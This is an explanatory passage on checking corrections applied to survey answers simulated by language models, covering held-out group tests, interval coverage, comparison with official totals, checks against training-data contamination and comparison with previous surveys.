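Before relying on a correction, a user can test it by hiding one group's real answers, correcting the model with everyone else's, and comparing the result with the hidden answers. Kim did this for each of the 14 groups, using simulated Koreans from two language models. One method started with the simulated rate for each group and updated it with real answers from that group. The hidden group's estimate stayed the same because the method had no real answers to update it with. With one of the models, that estimate was off by 14.4 points on average, whether Kim had surveyed 50 people in the other groups or 800. Using the average of the 800 as the estimate gave an error of 12.1 points.

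For a held-out group, the correction does no better than ignoring the group, and interviewing more people from other groups doesn't help. The same simulated answers were useful when Kim added them to the multilevel regression as another predictor. With 50 respondents and the better of the two language models, the error for held-out groups fell from 11.1 to 8.3 points. Kim devised this version after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test.

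The test can also expose a group that the simulation never covered. The profiles used to create Kim's simulated people included nobody under 19, so every simulated "teenager" was 19, while the teenagers in the real survey were 10 to 19. The simulated teenagers' answers differed by 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds and by 11.8 points from those of all real teenagers in the survey.

Users should check the stated uncertainty on hidden groups as well. A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. In Kim's tests, such intervals contained it 52 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the method and conditions.

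A second check uses independently counted totals, such as votes cast or driving licences issued. The user adds questions about these to the same simulated survey and corrects the answers in the same way. If the corrected answers imply that 75 per cent of adults voted, but the official count is 60 per cent, the correction has failed, perhaps because people who vote also write more or are more willing to answer surveys. The user must keep these totals out of the correction, because a method that forces the answers to match a total will always pass a check against that total.

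An estimate can be accurate overall because errors in its subgroups cancel out. The Xbox estimate was 0.6 points off nationally but 7 points off for white moderates. Krsteski and colleagues applied a single adjustment to all of one model's estimates of calorie intake. The error fell in six of the seven groups they list but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women. Where separate totals exist for women, regions or age groups, comparing the estimates with those too can help detect such errors.

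The third check is to ask about something that people answered only after the model's training data ended. Otherwise, the model may repeat poll results it learned in pretraining, even if the questions were left out of fine-tuning. For example, Cao and colleagues used answers from 2017 to 2022, and some of their models appeared in 2025. A model fails this check if its error is clearly higher on new questions than on older ones of the same kind and difficulty. The model must not have web search during the test, or it could look up the new results.

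Such tests are still rare. Kim compared answers simulated in 2026 with a survey from 2025. One model's stated knowledge cutoff was January 2025, and the other model's developer doesn't disclose one, so Kim does not treat the comparison as a forecast.

When a survey repeats a question, the corrected model's answers also need to be compared with the previous survey's results. In Kim's main test, the previous year's full results were off by 3.7 points on average, which was closer than any of the planned methods came with 100 new respondents. If support for a policy falls from 50 to 40 per cent after a scandal and the corrected model still predicts 50, it is no more accurate than last year's poll.
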